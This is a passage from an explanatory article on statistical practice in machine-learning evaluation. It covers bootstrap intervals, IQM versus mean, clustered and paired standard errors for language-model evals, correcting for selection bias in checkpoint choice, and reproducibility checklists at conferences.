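Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, are more pessimistic about small numbers of runs. They ran eight standard algorithms on 14 classic tasks, about 334,000 times per algorithm-task pair, so they knew the true averages almost exactly. They then tested bootstrap intervals on smaller samples of these runs. Most versions of the intervals needed 50 to 100 or more runs per task to be reliable, depending on how the tasks were weighted. One version was reliable with about ten, but its intervals were too wide to separate the algorithms.

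Their test was stricter than the check on DER, because all eight algorithms' intervals had to be correct at the same time. They also averaged ratios of performance instead of using the IQM. These differences probably explain part of the disagreement, so neither ten runs nor a hundred is a universal rule.

Jordan and colleagues estimate that reliable intervals would take at least 20 to 50 times as much computation as highly cited papers typically used. They recommend supplementing benchmarks with controlled experiments on how an algorithm works, since researchers can usually find a useful question that fits their budget. In their survey of reinforcement learning papers from NeurIPS 2022, 91% of the empirical papers compared performance, and roughly 35% of papers included experiments on how an algorithm works.

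A stratified bootstrap also keeps the tasks fixed, so its interval applies only to new runs on the same tasks. In the invented example, method A's mean has a standard error of 0.07 for new runs on these four tasks. If the four tasks are a random sample from a wider population, the standard error for that population is about 0.17. Agarwal and colleagues likewise got much wider intervals on 55 Atari games when they resampled the games as well as the runs. More seeds cannot reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks, and resampling tasks does not help if the benchmark left out an important kind of task.

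### Performance profiles and the probability of improvement

A performance profile shows the whole distribution of scores. For every threshold τ, it plots the share of runs that score above τ, with each task given equal weight. In the example, 75% of method A's runs score above 0.1, compared with all of method B's. Above 0.65, the shares are 42% for A and 25% for B. The two curves cross, so neither method is better at every threshold.

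The median of the pooled runs is the threshold where the profile crosses 50%, and the area under the profile is their mean if no score is negative. In this example, one run can move the profile by at most 1/12 at any point, however high its score.

The probability of improvement estimates how often a run of one method would beat a run of the other on a randomly chosen task. On each task, compare every run of A with every run of B, and count 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss:

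| Task | Points for A out of 9 | Probability that A beats B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 6% |
| 2 | 7.5 | 83% |
| 3 | 6 | 67% |
| 4 | 4.5 | 50% |
| Average | 4.6 | 51% |

The average is close to even, although the methods differ a lot on individual tasks. On task 3, method A wins two thirds of the comparisons but has the lower average score (0.50 against 0.60). A bootstrap can also give an interval for this probability.

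### When another summary is better

Method A has the higher IQM, but method B has the higher mean, 0.54 against 0.51. A team that calculates both and reports the more favourable one has made another selection. Agarwal and colleagues found that the ranking of Atari algorithms also changed with the summary statistic, so researchers should choose their main statistic before they see the results.

The IQM is useful for comparing typical performance when there are few runs and some extreme scores. A failed run counts as a low score, but how low it is doesn't affect the result. The IQM can also exclude whole tasks. Method B's IQM is its average on tasks 2 and 3, because its scores on the hardest and easiest tasks fill the bottom and top quarters, which the IQM leaves out.

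A mean is better when the total matters. For example, a company that trains a separate controller for each of 100 buildings pays for the energy wasted in all of them, including those where training failed. The scores then need a meaningful common unit, such as kilowatt-hours, so that no task dominates the mean because of an arbitrary scale.

The lower tail of scores is more relevant to someone who will train once and cannot easily try again. Agarwal and colleagues suggest averaging the lowest 25% of runs, which gives 0.05 for method A and 0.20 for method B. This average pools the tasks, so it partly measures performance on the hardest one. Comparing the worst runs on each task separately is a better measure of reliability. On task 3, the worst run scored 0.00 for method A and 0.55 for method B, though three runs are far too few to estimate a tail well.

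A failure rate is the clearest summary when a run either works or fails, or when one bad outcome is unacceptable. It should come with the number of runs and the definition of failure, which the team has to choose in advance. If 1 of 12 runs fails, the 95% interval for the failure rate is about 0.2% to 38%, assuming all runs have the same chance of failing.

### Standard errors for language models

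Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions on a test as a random sample from a larger population of possible questions. If sᵢ is the score on question i and s̄ is the average over n questions, the standard error is

SE = √[ Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² / (n(n − 1)) ]

If the model answers each question several times, sᵢ is its average score on that question. Treating every answer as a separate observation is a mistake, because answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together.

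Suppose a model answers 30 questions 16 times each, always getting half of the questions right and the other half wrong. Pooling the 480 answers gives a standard error of 2.3 points, which is wrong whether the score is meant to describe these 30 questions or similar questions in general. For similar questions, the right figure is 9.3 points, which comes from averaging the answers to each question first. For these 30 questions, the standard error is zero, because the model would get the same score every time.

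Groups of related questions need a similar correction. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong. The correction adds the products of the errors for every pair of questions in the same group:

SE² (grouped) = SE² + (1/n²) · Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions i and j that share a group. For one Anthropic model on DROP, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34. On MGSM, which has the same mathematics questions in several languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. Without the correction, a difference between two models could look far more certain than it is.

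Comparing models question by question usually gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them. Suppose models A and B answer the same 500 questions, and A scores 70% and B 66%. A alone is right on 50 questions, and B alone is right on 30. Treating the two scores as independent gives a standard error of 2.9 points for the difference and a 95% interval from −1.8 to 9.8. Subtracting B's score from A's on each question and calculating the standard error from those differences gives 1.8 points and an interval from 0.5 to 7.5.

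This gain in precision requires no extra testing, but it requires each model's score on every question. Miller therefore recommends publishing the difference between the models' mean scores, the standard error of that difference, and the correlation between their scores on each question. Readers can also use the correlation to calculate the paired standard error from the models' separate standard errors.

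Sampling several answers per question reduces the variance of the average score, but only to a limit. In an example where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, two answers per question reduce the variance by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number can reduce it by more than two thirds. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores, because doing so changes the model's behaviour. At a temperature of zero, the answers may stop varying without becoming more representative of the model's ability.

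All these standard errors apply to fixed models. To compare training methods, a team should average each run's score over the questions and calculate the standard error from the variation between runs.

### Shrinking a selected score, or testing again

Shrinkage corrects a winning score without a new test by moving it towards the average of the candidates:

corrected score = average + h² · (winning score − average)

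As before, h² is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true differences between checkpoints. Suppose 20 checkpoints average 50%, their scores have a standard deviation of 7 points, and each score has a standard error of 5 points. The variance of the scores is 49, of which 25 is noise, so h² is about 24/49, or 0.49. A winning score of 65% then shrinks to about 57%.

This simple version assumes that the true scores vary around one average. During training, early checkpoints are usually worse than late ones, so a team would do better to shrink the scores towards a smooth learning curve or to use only checkpoints from the plateau. The team also has to estimate h² from the same few scores. In the prompt-rewriting loops that Hu and Tang studied, the estimate from a single run with 16 selection items was imprecise.

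Across 151 runs with 16 items, shrinkage largely removed the average overstatement, but the average error for individual combinations of model and task still ranged from −8.5 to 5.8 points. The selection set was too easy or too hard for all the candidates at once, and shrinkage cannot correct this shared error because comparing the candidates with one another does not reveal it.

A fresh test can remove the bias from a reported gain. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the current one on 64 items that the search had never used for selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number in the search. It removed the average bias and reduced the typical error of the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. A single result could still easily be 6 points too high or too low, which is as large as many of the real gains. They estimate that measuring gains of a few points would take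 a few hundred unused items.

Berman and colleagues compared several corrections in simulated experiments and found no method that was always best. The uncorrected score worked well when one option was clearly better than the other, but when the options were similar, it was better to choose the winner on one part of the data, score it on another part, then swap the parts and average the two scores. Corrections reduce bias but often make the estimate noisier, which can hide a real improvement over the existing option.

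The uncorrected scores did best for deciding which option to use. Shrinking every checkpoint's score by the same factor would not change which one ranks first, so a team can choose a checkpoint by its uncorrected score and report its score from a fresh test.

### Reporting the result of a search

Holding back a test set leaves fewer items for selection. Xu, Zhang and colleagues propose SIREN, a method that lets every item in an evaluation pool serve both purposes at different times. They designed it for searches over prompts and programs, but a team could apply the same steps to a list of saved checkpoints:

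1. Finish the search and freeze the list of candidates. The evaluation pool must contain only items that the search did not use.
2. Split the pool at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
3. Use the scoring half to give each candidate a weight, with higher weights for higher scores.
4. Average the candidates' held-out scores using those weights.
5. Repeat with new splits (the main experiments use ten) and average the results.

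The confidence interval comes from a bootstrap that randomly reweights the items. Each item gets the same random weight for all models and search budgets, because an unusually hard item can affect all of them. The bootstrap takes little compute because it doesn't repeat the search, but this also means it can't show what a new search would find.

The estimate depends heavily on how the candidates are weighted. Candidate k, with a score sₖ between 0 and 1, gets a weight proportional to e^(sₖ/τ), and the main experiments set τ to 1. Two candidates that score 30% and 40% then get weights of 47.5% and 52.5%. This makes the estimate close to the plain average of all the candidates, so it is a poor estimate for a team that will install the top one. A smaller τ puts more weight on the top candidate, but that can make the intervals less reliable. In a simulation with nearly tied candidates, 95% intervals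 contained the true value only 89.8% of the time when all the weight went to the top candidate, compared with about 94% to 96% with smooth weights.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions with 11 language models. The highest score on the list was 1.0 to 3.1 points above the value SIREN is meant to estimate, depending on the subject and the search method, while SIREN's own average error was at most 0.2 points. Much of that difference arises because the highest score and SIREN estimate different things. When the researchers compared each method with fresh data for its own target, the average errors were almost equal, at 0.22 points for the highest score and 0.24 for SIREN. The winner's curse seems to have been small in these experiments, so they do not show that SIREN is more accurate than the highest score.

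A single fresh test is easier to explain and directly measures the model that a team will use. SIREN is more useful when test items are scarce and the team wants to evaluate a rule for choosing among candidates.

### Do conference checklists help?

NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, introduced a reproducibility checklist for its 2019 papers, which included a question about clearly defined error bars. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reports that 34% of reviewers found the authors' answers useful for judging the submission. Papers with more "yes" answers tended to have higher acceptance rates, but this does not show that the checklist improved the papers, since careful researchers may write better papers anyway.

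The conference now rejects submissions without a checklist, but authors may answer "no" to a question if they give a good reason. The instructions reprinted in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) give the example of error bars that would take too much computation. Under the version in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), answering "no" is generally not grounds for rejection. This makes sense for experiments that need a lot of computation, but it also means the checklist mainly enforces disclosure.

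Papers can answer "yes" on the basis of quite different evidence. *RL-IF* (2026), a reinforcement learning paper, justifies its "yes" with at least three seeds in every experiment and standard errors in its tables. *Focal Reward* (2026), which trains language models, justifies the same answer with averages over several evaluation runs and error bars for most experiments, but its justification does not mention repeated training. Under the guidelines, authors should state which source of variation their error bars cover, and readers need to check this before comparing two papers.

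A "no" answer can also be informative. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) answers "no" because it has no error bars, but explains that it reports three-seed averages and each method's best result across those seeds, so readers can at least see that some of the numbers are maxima.

*Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) studied checklists from language-processing conferences, where 62.7% of all answers were "yes". Papers with more "yes" answers were accepted more often, but those with "yes" for every item were accepted less often than this trend predicted. The study interprets that exception as a sign that reviewers judged the papers rather than the checklists. Some authors may also have answered "yes" to every item without much thought.

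Few checks go beyond what authors write about their own work. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) argues that checklists verify "intention, not execution". It notes that an AI assistant tested at NeurIPS in 2024 could check whether a paper claimed error bars, but not whether they came from real runs.

Checking the results directly takes a lot of work. In *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026), an AI agent tried to reproduce 133 results from submitted papers. It could not fully reproduce 68 of them, in 27 papers, with the available time or resources. Of the 48 items whose code ran successfully, three still had mismatched or incomplete output.

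Researchers also disagree about how much statistical reporting a conference should require. Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, considers the short question about error bars that NeurIPS introduced in 2021 reasonable, especially for reinforcement learning, where results can vary wildly, but objects to the longer statistical requirements added from 2023. Longer rules about error bars would not by themselves stop a paper from reporting the highest score of every run.

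### A short reporting template

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives a minimum reporting list that includes the number of runs, the seeds, the hardware, and a tuning procedure that covers both the baselines and the new method. The template below adds the checkpoint rule and the test conditions. Its entries describe a new, invented version of the block-stacking experiment.

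| What to report | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Checkpoint rule | We saved 20 checkpoints per run on a fixed schedule and chose the one with the highest score on 50 selection episodes. Ties went to the later checkpoint. |
| All runs | We trained ten runs and excluded none. They scored 22, 52, 55, 56, 57, 58, 58, 60, 61 and 61%. |
| Tuning budget | We tried three learning rates with five runs each for both methods, then trained the chosen settings with new seeds. |
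| Test settings | We tested each chosen checkpoint once on 200 unused episodes, with a limit of 200 steps and no exploratory actions. |
| Uncertainty | The average is 54%, with a 95% interval of 46 to 62% for variation between runs. One run in ten scored below 30%. |

For a language model, the test settings should also include the prompt, temperature, length limit, number of attempts and scoring software. A comparison needs to list the test settings for the baseline too. Publishing every run's scores takes almost no extra work and lets readers calculate other summaries. Agarwal and colleagues released all their individual runs for this reason.

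### When there is only one run

A team that can afford only one large training run can still avoid selection bias, because a fresh test is usually far cheaper than a second run. The team could do the following:

- Before training, fix the stopping point and the checkpoint rule. If there is no separate selection set, use the final checkpoint.
- Test the starting model and the chosen model once on the same unused questions or episodes, with the same settings.
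- Report the paired difference and its standard error, with repeated answers grouped by question.
- Publish the scores of all the checkpoints, and mention any earlier runs that the team stopped or discarded.
- List the settings tried on smaller models, and report how much those smaller runs varied.

Small runs give only a rough idea of how much large ones vary, so a single large run can support only a narrower claim. Patterson and colleagues distinguish a demonstration, which shows what a system can do, from a scientific study of an algorithm, and consider both valuable as long as researchers do not confuse them. A team with one run can report, for example, that its model improved by 8 points on a fresh test, with a standard error of 2, but not that the training method usually produces such a gain.
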